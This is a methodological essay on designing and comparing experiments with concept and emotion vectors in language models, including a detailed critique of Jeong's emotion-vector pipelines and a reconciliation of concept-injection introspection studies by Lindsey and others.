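The 16-cell design takes less than twice as many vectors as the nine-cell design, which changes one factor at a time, and estimates each effect with one eighth of the variance. Matching that precision with single changes would take 60 vectors, for example 20 at the baseline and five for each factor. The nine-cell design also uses the same baseline vector in every comparison, so an unusual baseline can make all eight factors look important. It estimates each factor's effect at the baseline, while the 16-cell design estimates the factor's average effect over the settings in the experiment.

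If a group of interactions turns out to have a large combined effect, SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure* advises using further runs to separate its members. It recommends starting with a resolution V design if resources allow.

For concept vectors, a resolution V design can take less work than the table suggests, because only the first five factors in the list change the stories. The other three (token position, layer and reference mean) affect only the analysis, and one pass through the model provides the activations at every layer and token. NIST's list includes a resolution V design for five factors in 16 runs. A researcher can generate 16 sets of stories according to that design, including neutral stories for the reference, and analyse each set in all eight combinations of the other three factors. This covers 128 of the 256 cells with 16,000 emotional stories and keeps all 28 two-factor interactions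 separate.

The 128 results are not independent observations, because each set of stories produces eight of them. For the five factors that change the stories, the error must be estimated from differences between story sets. Repeating the 16 sets with new prompts makes this estimate possible. The number of stories should stay fixed because it affects the noise in a vector, and the calculation relies on equal noise in every cell.

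### Combinations that cannot exist

Some factors can't be crossed. Comprehension-based extraction has no decoding temperature, because the model reads existing texts and generates no tokens. A 2×2 design crossing extraction method (reading or generation) with temperature (0 or 1) would therefore have two identical reading cells.

Temperature is nested within generation, which means that its levels exist only at that level of the other factor. The design has three real cells: reading (*r*), generation at temperature 0 (*g*₀) and generation at temperature 1 (*g*₁). With one vector in each, the total sum of squares splits into

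(2/3)·|(*g*₀ + *g*₁)/2 − *r*|² + (1/2)·|*g*₁ − *g*₀|².

The first part compares reading with the average of the two generation cells, and the second compares the temperatures. There is no interaction to estimate. The first part also depends on the chosen temperatures, so the researcher should report them with the result.

Redefining a factor can sometimes remove the nesting. "Reading or generation" combines who wrote the text with what comes before it in the prompt. Saved stories allow these to be separate factors. The model itself, another model or a person can write the stories, and each story can appear alone or as the reply to a request. All six combinations are possible. Scherbakov and colleagues' comparison of prompt formats covers the second factor for stories by other models.

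Stories are nested within writers, because the seventeenth story by the INT8 model has no counterpart among those by the 16-bit model. Layers are nested within networks. Layer 12 is halfway through SmolLM2 but less than halfway through Mistral, so a design with both networks should define the levels of the layer factor as relative depths.

Some cells that are possible in principle still fail when run. Gemma-3 1B, for example, produced invalid values in fp16 beyond layer 12. If a cell is missing, the effects overlap and the sum of squares no longer splits exactly among them. Software can still test each effect after adjusting for all the others, but the shares then don't add up to 1, as Stevens and Oksanen note. A fractional design has no spare cells, so it is safer to test a few stories in each of its 16 cells before generating the rest.

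### Prompts as a sample

The claim "INT8 changes emotion vectors" is usually meant to cover untested prompts, so an experiment with a single prompt can't support it, however many stories the experiment uses.

A factor is fixed if the claim is only about the levels in the experiment, and random if those levels are a sample from a larger population to which the claim applies. Numerical precision is fixed here, because INT8 and 16-bit are themselves of interest. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats essay tasks and raters as random, because others could have taken their place, and task type as fixed, because every version of the test includes both types.

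If prompts are treated as a random factor, the effect of precision has to be judged against how much that effect varies between prompts, since INT8 may turn the vector one way for some prompts and the opposite way for others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states the general rule that averaging within a design reduces random components but not the contribution of a fixed choice such as the temperature or the model.

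That paper also requires all prompt variants to measure the same thing, for example by using the same task and answer format. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a basic prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and one that imitates document retrieval as a sample from a wider universe of prompts. These look more like deliberately chosen strategies than a random sample. For emotion vectors, it would be better to have several people write requests for a frightening story and draw from those requests at random.

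Generalisability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a framework for such designs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of the brands that chatbots recommend, describes its two stages. A G study estimates how much variance each source contributes. A D study then predicts how reliable the average would be with different numbers of prompts, repetitions or models, which shows where further effort would help most.

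*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures for such an analysis of concept vectors. The researchers studied 20 concepts, such as humour and hedging, in three models. For each concept, a model answered 100 questions under five pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair encouraging the concept and the other discouraging it. Each combination of prompt pair and question gave one activation difference, which the researchers scaled to length 1.

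On average over concepts and layers, the prompt pair accounted for 0.16 of the sum of squares, the question for 0.42 and their interaction for 0.42. The three models were similar, with 0.14 to 0.18 for the prompt pair. Robertson and colleagues conclude that steering with one vector is difficult mainly because different questions require different directions, and that the effect of the prompts was too small to matter. When they gave the five prompt pairs different weights, the new vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original.

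However, reweighting the same five pairs doesn't show what five new ones would do. The published shares allow a rough D study of that question, which Robertson and colleagues did not carry out. Five prompt pairs have 4 degrees of freedom, 100 questions have 99 and the interaction has 4 × 99 = 396. Dividing the shares by these numbers gives 0.0400, 0.00424 and 0.00106. The last figure estimates the variance specific to one combination. Subtracting it from the other two, and dividing by the number of vectors for each prompt pair (100) or question (5), gives their variances:

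prompt pair: (0.0400 − 0.00106)/100 = 0.00039

question: (0.00424 − 0.00106)/5 = 0.00064.

Averaging over *P* prompt pairs and *Q* questions divides the prompt-pair variance by *P*, the question variance by *Q* and the interaction variance by *PQ*. The table shows all variances multiplied by 100,000.

| Source | Variance in a single difference | Error in the mean, 5 prompt pairs × 100 questions | Error in the mean, 20 prompt pairs × 25 questions |
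|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 39 | 7.79 | 1.95 |
| Question | 64 | 0.64 | 2.55 |
| Interaction | 106 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Total | 209 | 8.64 | 4.70 |

The prompts have the smallest share of the sum of squares but cause about 90 per cent of the error in the final vector, because there are only five pairs of them. If two laboratories each wrote their own five pairs, their vectors would differ mainly because of the prompts. Using 20 pairs with 25 questions each would take the same number of texts and reduce the error by 46 per cent. The calculation treats averages over many concepts and layers as if they described one vector, and it assumes that the prompt pairs, which GPT-5 wrote, resemble a random sample. It also can't separate the interaction from noise, because each combination had only one pair of answers.

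*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured variance components in text written by models. Prompts explained 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of ideas, but only 4 per cent of the variance in their number. The importance of prompts therefore depends on the outcome measured, and these figures can't be applied to concept vectors. According to the study, a design without repeated sampling may also attribute random variation to the prompt or the model.

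Estimates from only a few levels of a factor can be very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether differences between models on safety benchmarks would persist with other benchmarks and other scaffolds (the software around a model). Using five models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, it estimated a reliability coefficient of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 0.88. Likewise, a pilot with five prompts can suggest that more are needed but gives only a rough idea of how many.

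## A worked case of emotion vectors in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B

In April 2026, Jeong published two papers on emotion vectors in small language models. The first concluded that vectors separate emotions better when a model writes the texts itself than when it reads existing ones. The second notes that the two largest models in the earlier study, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, had run at INT8. It then compares four pipelines in each model to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the extraction method, precision and other settings.

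His figures show that the pipelines give very different results, but not why. Pipelines that he presents as differing in one respect differ in several, and he ran each only once.

### Reading and generation in the first study

The first study measured separation by the average cosine between emotion vectors, where lower is better. Generation gave a lower value than the other method in all seven comparisons, with a mean difference of 0.147.

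Jeong's significance test and effect size come from SmolLM2 alone, where the difference was 0.308. If SmolLM2 is one of the seven comparisons, the other six have a mean difference of (7 × 0.147 − 0.308)/6 = 0.12, so SmolLM2 is not typical.

If each method were equally likely to win each comparison, the chance of one method winning all seven would be 2/2⁷, or about 0.016. Sampling noise could still explain the result, because it could lower the average for generation in every model.

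The two methods also used different texts. For comprehension, the models read 60 fixed passages, three for each of 20 emotions. Jeong checked these with a seven-category emotion classifier, which gave the expected category for 14 of the 15 passages about being happy, sad, angry, afraid or calm, but for only 13 of the 45 others. He attributes the lower match rate to the classifier's coarse categories, which is plausible for emotions such as "brooding". It is unknown whether the passages express these emotions as clearly as the models' own stories did.

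Instruction tuning improved the separation of the generation-based vectors and left that of the comprehension-based ones unchanged. Jeong therefore recommends generation for instruction-tuned models and comprehension for base models. The pattern would also arise if tuned models write clearer emotional stories.

The first study apparently ran both Mistral and Llama 3.1 at INT8 for both methods, so precision can't explain why the methods differed within either model. It could only change the size of that difference or distort comparisons with the smaller models.

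### Four pipelines and four correlations

In the second paper, Jeong compares RDMs rather than average cosines. A rank correlation ignores the average level of the cosines, so a low correlation between two methods neither confirms nor refutes the claim that one of them separates emotions better.

The four pipelines are:

- A: the model reads fixed passages at 16 bits. This is the pipeline of the twelve-model comparison.
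- B: a generation pipeline that the paper describes in conflicting ways.
- C: the generation pipeline of the first study, repeated at 16 bits.
- D: the same generation pipeline at INT8.

| Pipelines compared | What the contrast is meant to measure | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Method (reading or generation) | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| B and C | Settings within generation | 0.019 | 0.033 |
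| C and D | Precision | 0.215 | 0.527 |
| A and D | A mixture of all three | 0.409 | 0.325 |

Jeong concludes that the method has a real effect, much stronger in Mistral than in Llama. He considers the settings within generation the largest source of disagreement, because both models give correlations near zero. He thinks precision also matters, again more in Mistral. From the last row he concludes that a single correlation between two studies can mislead in opposite directions for different models, so researchers should change one thing at a time.

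He acknowledges several limits. He tested two models and only one quantised format, and he calls the precision result a pilot. He changed the eight generation settings together, so he can't say which matters most. He also accepts that the first study's result in favour of generation may hold only for its settings, and he doesn't claim that either method gives the correct vectors.

### Conflicting descriptions of pipeline B

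In the text, Jeong defines B as the first study's generation pipeline at INT8 and says that B and D are interchangeable. If they were, the B–C and C–D correlations would have to be equal, but they are 0.019 and 0.215 in Mistral, and 0.033 and 0.527 in Llama.

In a figure caption, he instead describes B as a 16-bit pipeline with the first study's original settings. This can't be right either, because he built C with exactly those settings at 16 bits. B and C would then be the same pipeline, and with greedy decoding their RDMs should correlate at close to 1.

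The numbers make sense only if B was a different generation pipeline. Jeong explains the contrast by listing two values for each of the eight settings. One value in each pair matches C, so the other presumably belongs to B.

| Setting | A | B, as inferred | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Fixed passages | The model's own stories | The model's own stories |
| Prompts | None | One | Five templates |
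| Texts per emotion | Probably three | One | Ten or 50 |
| Decoding | None | Random | Greedy |
| Length limit | None | 100 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Token position | Last | Last | Midpoint of the story |
| Layer | 13 in Mistral, 12 in Llama | Lowest average cosine | 16 |
| Chat template | Apparently none | No | Yes |
| Reference | Mean over all emotions | Mean over all emotions | Mean over neutral stories |

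The extraction scripts would show which description is right, but they don't seem to be public, although Jeong names them and says he released them with the intermediate results. The documentation of *Neural MRI*, his program for visualising the inside of language models, covers only extraction from passages, with three for each of 20 emotions. That supports the figure of three for pipeline A, although the second paper may have used a different set. The program doesn't support Mistral 7B, so it can't have produced the Mistral vectors.

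### The method contrast changes more than the method

The comparison of A and C holds precision fixed, and Jeong describes it as the cleanest one between reading and generation. But A and C also differ in token position, layer, chat template, reference, the number of texts and who wrote them.

Those first four differences are among the eight settings that Jeong blames for the near-zero correlation between B and C. If they can remove almost all correlation between two generation pipelines, they could also explain much of the disagreement between A and C. So when he claims that the settings matter more than the method, he is comparing two contrasts that share some of the same changes.

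If B had the settings in the table, comparing A and B would be a better test of the method, because the two pipelines have the same settings in the last four rows. Jeong's figure has a cell for this pair, but he doesn't discuss the result. It would be hard to interpret anyway, because B has only one story per emotion.

The difference in layer could affect the two models unequally. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, a study of emotion vectors in two other open models, found that the early layers of Gemma-4-E4B strongly encode how pleasant an emotion is, but that this encoding is lost towards the later layers. Apertus-8B doesn't encode pleasantness in its early layers but does at middle depth. So moving from layer 13 to layer 16 in Mistral may not have the same effect as moving from 12 to 16 in Llama, and part of the gap between 0.091 and 0.355 may come from this difference.

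The change of reference may matter less. If vectors of length 1 are all equally similar to their mean, subtracting the mean changes every cosine but not their order, so the rank correlation stays the same. The reference affects the rank correlation only to the extent that some emotions lie closer to the mean than others. Subtracting the mean from the existing vectors of C would show roughly how large this effect is.

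### What a single run can show

Jeong reports no second run of any pipeline, so a correlation near zero may reflect noise rather than a different arrangement of emotions.

Even without noise in the vectors, the smallest correlations would be too imprecise to rank. Twenty emotions give 190 pairs. If these pairs were independent, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 1/√189, or 0.07. The real error is probably larger, because each emotion appears in 19 pairs. The Mistral correlations of 0.019 and 0.091 are therefore indistinguishable from each other and from zero, so they aren't evidence that the settings matter more than the method. In Llama, the corresponding correlations are further apart, at 0.033 and 0.355.

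But B's single story per emotion could explain that gap, and the noise model from the discussion of precision gives a rough estimate of how much of it. Let *R* be the expected correlation between the RDMs from two independent runs of one pipeline. If B and C had the same true arrangement of emotions and independent errors, their RDMs would have an expected correlation of √(*R*_B · *R*_C). The table uses the same borrowed noise level and spread of cosines as before, with errors distributed over either 60 or 4,096 dimensions.

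| Distinct stories per emotion in C | Expected correlation of B and C, 60 dimensions | Expected correlation of B and C, 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.045 | 0.45 |

If the errors lie in 60 dimensions, noise alone would produce correlations like the 0.019 and 0.033 that Jeong found, even if the other seven settings had no effect, but if the errors are spread over every dimension, something else must have contributed. The expected correlations depend on assumptions from other experiments, but using one story per emotion keeps them below 0.5 in both cases.

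A mistake in matching the emotions could also give a correlation near zero in both models. The *Neural MRI* documentation lists the emotions in the order happy, sad, calm and so on, while the second paper lists them alphabetically. If one script saved its RDM in the first order and another in the second, correlating them entry by entry would compare unrelated pairs of emotions. The caption also describes all the RDMs as having 21 rows, but C and D have only 20 emotions and lack pipeline A's neutral category. Nothing indicates that such a mistake occurred, but ruling it out would take only minutes.

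### Why the contrasts do not add up

Jeong describes the comparison of A and D as a mixture of the other three contrasts. However, going from A to C changes the method and several settings, and going from C to D changes only precision. These two steps lead from A to D without involving B, so the correlation between B and C doesn't show how the difference between A and D arises.

If the changes along this route were unrelated, the expected correlation between A and D would be the product of the correlations for the route's two steps. That gives 0.091 × 0.215 = 0.02 for Mistral and 0.355 × 0.527 = 0.19 for Llama. The actual correlations are 0.409 for Mistral and 0.325 for Llama.

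The Mistral result is particularly odd because A and D agree much better than A and C do, even though A and D differ in everything that separates A from C and in precision as well. To produce this result, rounding the weights would have to reverse much of the effect of switching from reading to generation. That is mathematically possible, but there is no obvious reason why it should happen.

One can also ask whether noise alone would explain the three correlations. Suppose A, C and D all measure one arrangement of emotions with independent errors. The correlation between A and C is then √(*R*_A · *R*_C), and the other two pairs follow the same pattern. Solving for *R*_C gives

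*R*_C = ρ_AC · ρ_CD / ρ_AD,

and the corresponding formulas give *R*_A and *R*_D.

| Model | *R*_A | *R*_C | *R*_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

This explanation fits the Llama results well. C and D use the same prompts and the same number of stories, so they should be about equally noisy, and their values of 0.58 and 0.48 are close. An effect of precision therefore isn't needed to explain the correlation of 0.527 between them. The value for A is lower, which could reflect noise from a few passages or a real effect of the method, and the calculation can't distinguish between the two.

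Noise alone is an unconvincing explanation for the Mistral results, because D would have to contain almost none and C little else. However, the estimate for D is very sensitive to the correlation between A and C. If that correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.091, *R*_D would fall to 0.44, while *R*_C would rise only to 0.11. *R*_C is low in both cases, so something may have gone wrong in the 16-bit run. The first thing to check is whether many of its stories were repetitive or broke off before the midpoint, which could explain why C agrees so poorly with both A and D.

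### More agreement read as more disagreement

Jeong warns against reading the correlation between A and D as a measure of precision, but his account of the resulting error is partly reversed. He writes that a reader would overestimate the disagreement due to precision in Mistral by a factor of about 1.9. That factor is the A–D correlation divided by the C–D correlation (0.409/0.215), and a higher correlation means less disagreement. Measured as 1 − ρ, disagreement is 0.591 between A and D and 0.785 between C and D, so the reader would underestimate it by 25 per cent. Jeong writes that the reader would underestimate the disagreement in Llama, but the figures there are 0.675 and 0.473, so the reader would overestimate it by 43 per cent.

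He states this correctly in the introduction, where he refers to similarity rather than disagreement. His explanation for Mistral depends on the slip, though his warning that a mixed comparison can mislead in either direction does not. He argues that the method and the settings add to the disagreement caused by precision, which would make the correlation between A and D lower than that between C and D, but it is almost twice as high.

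He also writes that the first study reported the comparison between A and D. It can't have, because he built pipeline A for the second paper.

### What survives

The most secure finding is that a researcher can't substitute the published output of one pipeline for that of the other, whatever the cause of the difference. When applied to the same model, two pipelines described as extracting emotion vectors produced RDMs with a correlation of 0.091 in Mistral and 0.355 in Llama. Jeong is also right that a phrase such as "emotion vectors from generated samples" doesn't describe a method well enough for others to compare results. The low cosines between vectors from different types of prompt support the same point.

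The first study's lower average cosines for generation are valid measurements, but they aren't good evidence of better separation. His correction about INT8 also holds for comparisons between his large and small models.

The explanations are much weaker. The data don't establish that generation settings matter more than the choice between reading and generation, or that INT8 rearranges the emotions in Mistral. They also don't show that Mistral is more sensitive to precision than Llama, because that conclusion rests on one comparison per model and on the doubtful 16-bit run in Mistral.

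### The runs that would settle the rest

Jeong could run some checks without generating new text. He reports saving pipeline A's vectors at every layer, so he can compare A with C at layer 16 in both models. He can also subtract the mean from the vectors of C and D, match the emotions by name, and count the distinct stories behind each vector. To see how much sample size alone lowers the correlation, he could build an RDM from one story per emotion in C and correlate it with an RDM built from C's other stories.

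The remaining questions require new stories, generated at a temperature above 0. For each model, it is enough to generate stories with the 16-bit version, the INT8 version and an unrelated language model, using the same prompts for all three. Both versions of the model then process all the stories, each preceded by its prompt, so that the activations always come from the same layers and positions.

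Six sets of prompts with 17 stories each would give 102 stories per category from each writer. With 20 emotions and a neutral category, that is 2,142 stories per writer. Mistral and Llama can share the unrelated writer, so the experiment needs five writers and 10,710 stories. Six sets are just enough for the sign-flip test, and they can be split into two groups of three to measure self-agreement.

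| What changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sets (one half or the other) | Writer and reader | How well does the pipeline agree with itself? |
| Reader (16-bit or INT8) | Stories | Does rounding change the activations? |
| Writer (16-bit or INT8) | Reader | Does rounding change the stories enough to matter? |
| Writer (the 16-bit version or the unrelated model) | Reader | Does it matter whether the model wrote the texts itself? |

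To make the correlation between writers comparable with the self-agreement in the first row, the researcher should take each writer's stories from a different half of the prompts. If the two halves of the 16-bit stories give Mistral RDMs that correlate at 0.25, a correlation of 0.215 between 16-bit and INT8 stories would be about what new stories produce without any change in precision. If the halves correlate at 0.9, the same 0.215 would be strong evidence that rounding changes what the model writes about emotions.

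*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* crossed writers with readers using two other models, Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B, each of which read its own stories and the other's. In both readers, the second principal component of the emotion vectors correlated more strongly with arousal (how excited or calm an emotion is) for Gemma's stories (up to 0.45) than for Apertus's (at most 0.21). If each model had read only its own stories, this effect of the stories could have been mistaken for a difference between the models' representations.

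The same stories could also be used to test most of Jeong's eight settings separately. Cutting a story off after 100 tokens gives the same text as generating it with a 100-token limit, because the limit doesn't affect the tokens before it. Keeping only one prompt or one story per emotion reproduces those settings too, and token position, layer and reference can be varied in the analysis. Only greedy decoding and removing the chat template require new stories.

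## Judging a disagreement from the published papers alone

Readers can often tell, without rerunning either experiment, whether two papers disagree about a model or only about how to measure it. Most papers describe their pipelines well enough for a reader to list the differences, and some give enough numbers for a reader to convert one paper's result to the other's measure.

### A procedure for two papers

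1. Write down each paper's claim together with its measure, for example "the model answered yes in 38 per cent of trials".
2. Make a table with a column for each paper and a row for each pipeline choice. The nine choices from the first section cover extraction. A steering experiment also needs rows for the strength, the tokens at which the vector is added, the prompt and the scoring rule.
3. Mark each row as same, different or unknown. If a paper doesn't state its precision, for instance, that row is unknown. Check the main text against the captions and appendices, because they can conflict, as they do for Jeong's pipeline B.
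4. For each difference, work out in which direction it would move the result and, if possible, how far.
5. Look for self-agreement, repeated runs or confidence intervals. A gap no larger than the noise needs no further explanation.
6. Convert the results to one measure if the published numbers allow it.
7. Decide what the disagreement is about. If the known differences in method could produce the whole gap, the papers may disagree only about the instrument. If a gap remains on a common measure and no difference in method could account for it, they disagree about the model. In other cases the question stays open, but the table shows which run would settle it.

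Studies of concept injection are a useful test of this procedure because their results seem to conflict widely. In these experiments, a researcher adds a concept vector to a model's activations and asks the model whether it detects anything.

### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey told several Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" into their activations and would do so in half of the trials. He then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. He used his one-prompt recipe to extract vectors for 50 words, such as "dust" and "poetry", and subtracted the mean over 100 other words. He started adding the vector just before the question and continued until the end of the reply.

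Another model judged the replies, counting one as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The required order excludes cases in which a model writes an out-of-place word and then infers from it that something is wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The model mostly failed to report weaker injections, and stronger ones produced garbled text or replies that were only about the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported one.

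These rates are imprecise. If Lindsey ran one trial per word, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 20 per cent runs from 11 to 33 per cent. He found no false alarms in 100 trials, but the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 per cent. He also chose the best layer and strength from the results, which makes the success rate slightly too high.

### The studies side by side

Three later studies used open-weight models. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the experiment with 500 words in Gemma 3 27B. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

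| | Lindsey | Macar and colleagues | Hahami and colleagues | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
| Vector | Last token of one prompt, minus the mean for 100 words | Same recipe | Mean over all prompt tokens, minus the mean for other words or contrasting sentences | Principal component of paired prompts |
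| Layer | About two-thirds deep | 37 of 62 | Eight layers from 0 to 30, tested separately | 21 to 42 of 64, all at once |
| Strength | 2 or 4 | 4 | 1 to 5, with vectors scaled to length 1 | 20 |
| Question | Is there an injected thought, and what is it about? | Same question | Was there one at a given sentence, yes or no? | Was there one in the previous message? (24 prompts) |
| Measure | Reports it and names the concept | Reports it | Shift of scores towards "yes" | Probability of "yes" |
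| Result | About 20% | 38.2% | Same shift on unrelated questions | 0.3% or 39.9%, depending on the prompt |

The table has no row for precision, which Hahami and colleagues don't state. Rounding probably didn't change the vectors much, since they come from fixed prompts, but it could still affect close decisions between "yes" and "no".

The studies also added the vector at different tokens. Lindsey was still injecting it while the model answered. Hahami and colleagues injected it only at the tokens of one sentence. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected it during an earlier exchange and removed it before the question, so the model could use only what it had stored from that exchange.

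### Two success rates that nearly agree

Gemma's 38.2 per cent can't be compared directly with Claude's 20 per cent because it counts every reply that reports an injected thought, even one that names the wrong concept. Macar and colleagues found that when Gemma reported an injection, it named the right concept in 46.9 per cent of cases for words it rarely detected and in 66.1 per cent for words it detected at least 90 per cent of the time. Lindsey's measure, which also requires the right concept, would therefore put Gemma between 18 per cent (0.469 × 38.2) and 25 per cent (0.661 × 38.2).

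The two results are indistinguishable when compared on the same measure, so there is no disagreement left to explain. The studies used different judges, though, and their agreement may be partly a coincidence.

Lindsey and Macar and colleagues seem to differ on which words are easiest to detect. Lindsey found that Claude did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In Gemma, the most detectable words tended to be concrete and distinctive, such as "garlic" and "scorpions", while "irony" and "karma" were never detected. The difference between the models could be real, since the recipe is the same and Gemma's ranking of words was stable when Macar and colleagues changed the trial number in the prompt (mean rank correlation 0.88). However, Lindsey's ranking also depends on whether the model names the concept, so comparing the models would require Claude's detection rates alone.

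### Converting strengths

At strength α, a vector *v* moves an activation by a distance of α|*v*|, so the same α moves activations by different distances if the vectors have different lengths. In the Gemma study, the vectors had a mean length of 4,664, so strength 4 moved activations by 4 × 4,664 = 18,656 on average. In the Llama study, all vectors had length 1, so strength 4 moved activations by 4. If someone scaled the Gemma vectors to length 1 and kept strength 4, the activations would move only about 0.02 per cent as far as in the original study. They would almost certainly find no detection, but they could not conclude anything about Gemma from that result.

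Because these models rescale each activation *h* before a layer uses it, the next layer responds to the relative push, α|*v*|/|*h*|. To give model 2 the same relative push as model 1, the strength has to be

α₂ = α₁ · (|*v*₁|/|*h*₁|) · (|*h*₂|/|*v*₂|).

For Llama 3.1 8B, Bhandari and Wade measured a mean activation length of 9.4 at the middle layer. With vectors of length 1, strength 4 in Llama is a relative push of 4/9.4 = 43 per cent. Converting a strength from Gemma requires the length of Gemma's activations at layer 37 as well as the length of the vectors. If the activations had length 40,000, strength 4 in Gemma would be a relative push of 18,656/40,000 = 47 per cent, and the matching strength in Llama would be 0.47 × 9.4 = 4.4. If Gemma's activations were twice as long, the matching strength would be 2.2.

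Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added their vectors at 22 layers. If each vector had length 1, which is usual for principal components, their sum at strength 20 would have length 22 × 20 = 440 if they all pointed the same way, or √22 × 20 ≈ 94 if they were perpendicular to one another. They used strengths of 10 and 2.5 for their two larger models, so a unit of strength has no fixed meaning even within one study.

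The same strength setting can also push harder for some words than for others. Vector lengths in Gemma had a standard deviation of 982, so at strength 4 the push was about 14,700 for a word with a vector one standard deviation shorter than the mean and 22,600 for a word with one that much longer. This difference probably explains little about which words Gemma detected, because vector length and detection rate had a rank correlation of only −0.15.

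Scherbakov and colleagues' convention of scaling vectors to the typical activation length avoids most of these problems, because α is then the relative push.

### Early or late layers

Hahami and colleagues conclude that Llama can use information about an injection only if the injection occurs in the first few layers. Lindsey, and Macar and colleagues, got their best results from injections more than halfway through the model. Two choices in the method could explain part of this difference.

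Token position is one confound. Lindsey's recipe uses the last token, where the activation at an early layer contains little information about the word. An average over all tokens includes the word itself, so it gives a usable vector even at layer 0. Adding that vector at layer 0 is much like changing the words of the text.

The other is the scaling. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so activations usually get longer with depth. A vector kept at its original length tends to grow with them, while one scaled to length 1 stays the same. Suppose the activations in Llama have length 1 at layer 0 and 30 at layer 30, with the measured 9.4 in between. A vector of length 1 injected at strength 5 is then 500 per cent of the activations' length at layer 0, 53 per cent in the middle and 17 per cent at layer 30. A model could look insensitive at later layers because the injections there are relatively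 weak.

This can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector at one of ten sentences and asked the model which one it was. The model was right up to 88 per cent of the time when the injection was at layer 2, but no better than chance from layer 11 to layer 20. They used strengths from 2 to 20, which in the middle of the model is a relative push of about 20 to 210 per cent, so weak injections probably didn't cause the failure at those layers.

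The result may also depend on which tokens receive the injection. If only one sentence receives it, later layers have to carry the information from there to the answer, and a late injection leaves few layers for this. In Lindsey's experiment, the vector was present at the answer. The early-layer result may therefore apply only to injections elsewhere in the text, and it doesn't hold for all of those, since Qwen could respond to an injection at layers 21 to 42 in an earlier message.

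### The wording of the prompt

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the intervention with six background conditions. With a description much like Lindsey's and no further text, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to only 0.3 per cent. They then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without.

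An explanation wasn't always necessary to improve accuracy. When the question was only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy (the average of the rates of correct yes and correct no answers) was 68 per cent without a document and highest, at 84 per cent, with meaningless filler text as long as the explanation. A single prompt can therefore give a very misleading impression of what a model can do.

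Macar and colleagues call detection "somewhat robust" to wording. Three of their seven prompts gave moderate detection without false alarms in both Gemma and the larger Qwen3-235B. One of these three let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so the model could mention the injected word without claiming an injection. Lindsey tried the same change and still found 18 per cent detection.

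Prompts that didn't mention injections did much worse than prompts that did. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Even the trial number can matter. Gemma gave no false alarms in trials numbered 1 to 10, but the words "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples.

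Prompt wording may also explain a conflict over Qwen2.5-72B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel could not reproduce the effect in this model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues themselves measured 55 per cent accuracy without a document, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, and 79 to 94 per cent with any of the five documents. If Singh and colleagues used a prompt without such a document, the two results are compatible.

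One disagreement does concern the models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, mainly because false alarms rose to 97 per cent. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, false alarms occurred in 0.8 per cent of cases. Differences in vector, layer or strength cannot explain this gap, because false alarms occur when nothing is injected. The prompt was the same in both, so the remaining explanations are the models themselves and perhaps the precision at which they ran.

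### What counts as noticing

Sceptics offer separate explanations for the two parts of a successful reply, the "yes" and the name of the concept.

Hahami and colleagues found that Llama's "yes" reflected a general shift in its answers. Without an injection, the score for "NO" was 3.96 higher than the score for "YES". At layer 0 and strength 5, the injection moved the difference by 3.19 towards "YES". It also moved the difference by 3.22 on factual questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

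Lindsey had tested 20 such questions in Claude and found no increase in yes answers. He counted written answers, while Hahami and colleagues measured scores, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. If only the two words are possible, a score difference of 3.96 in favour of "no" gives "yes" a probability of 2 per cent, and a shift of 3.19 raises this to 32 per cent. If a factual question starts from a difference of 10, a shift of 3.22 raises the probability only from 0.005 to 0.1 per cent, which would be too small to detect in a few hundred answers. Lindsey's control therefore can't rule out a general shift, though it is no evidence that Claude had one.

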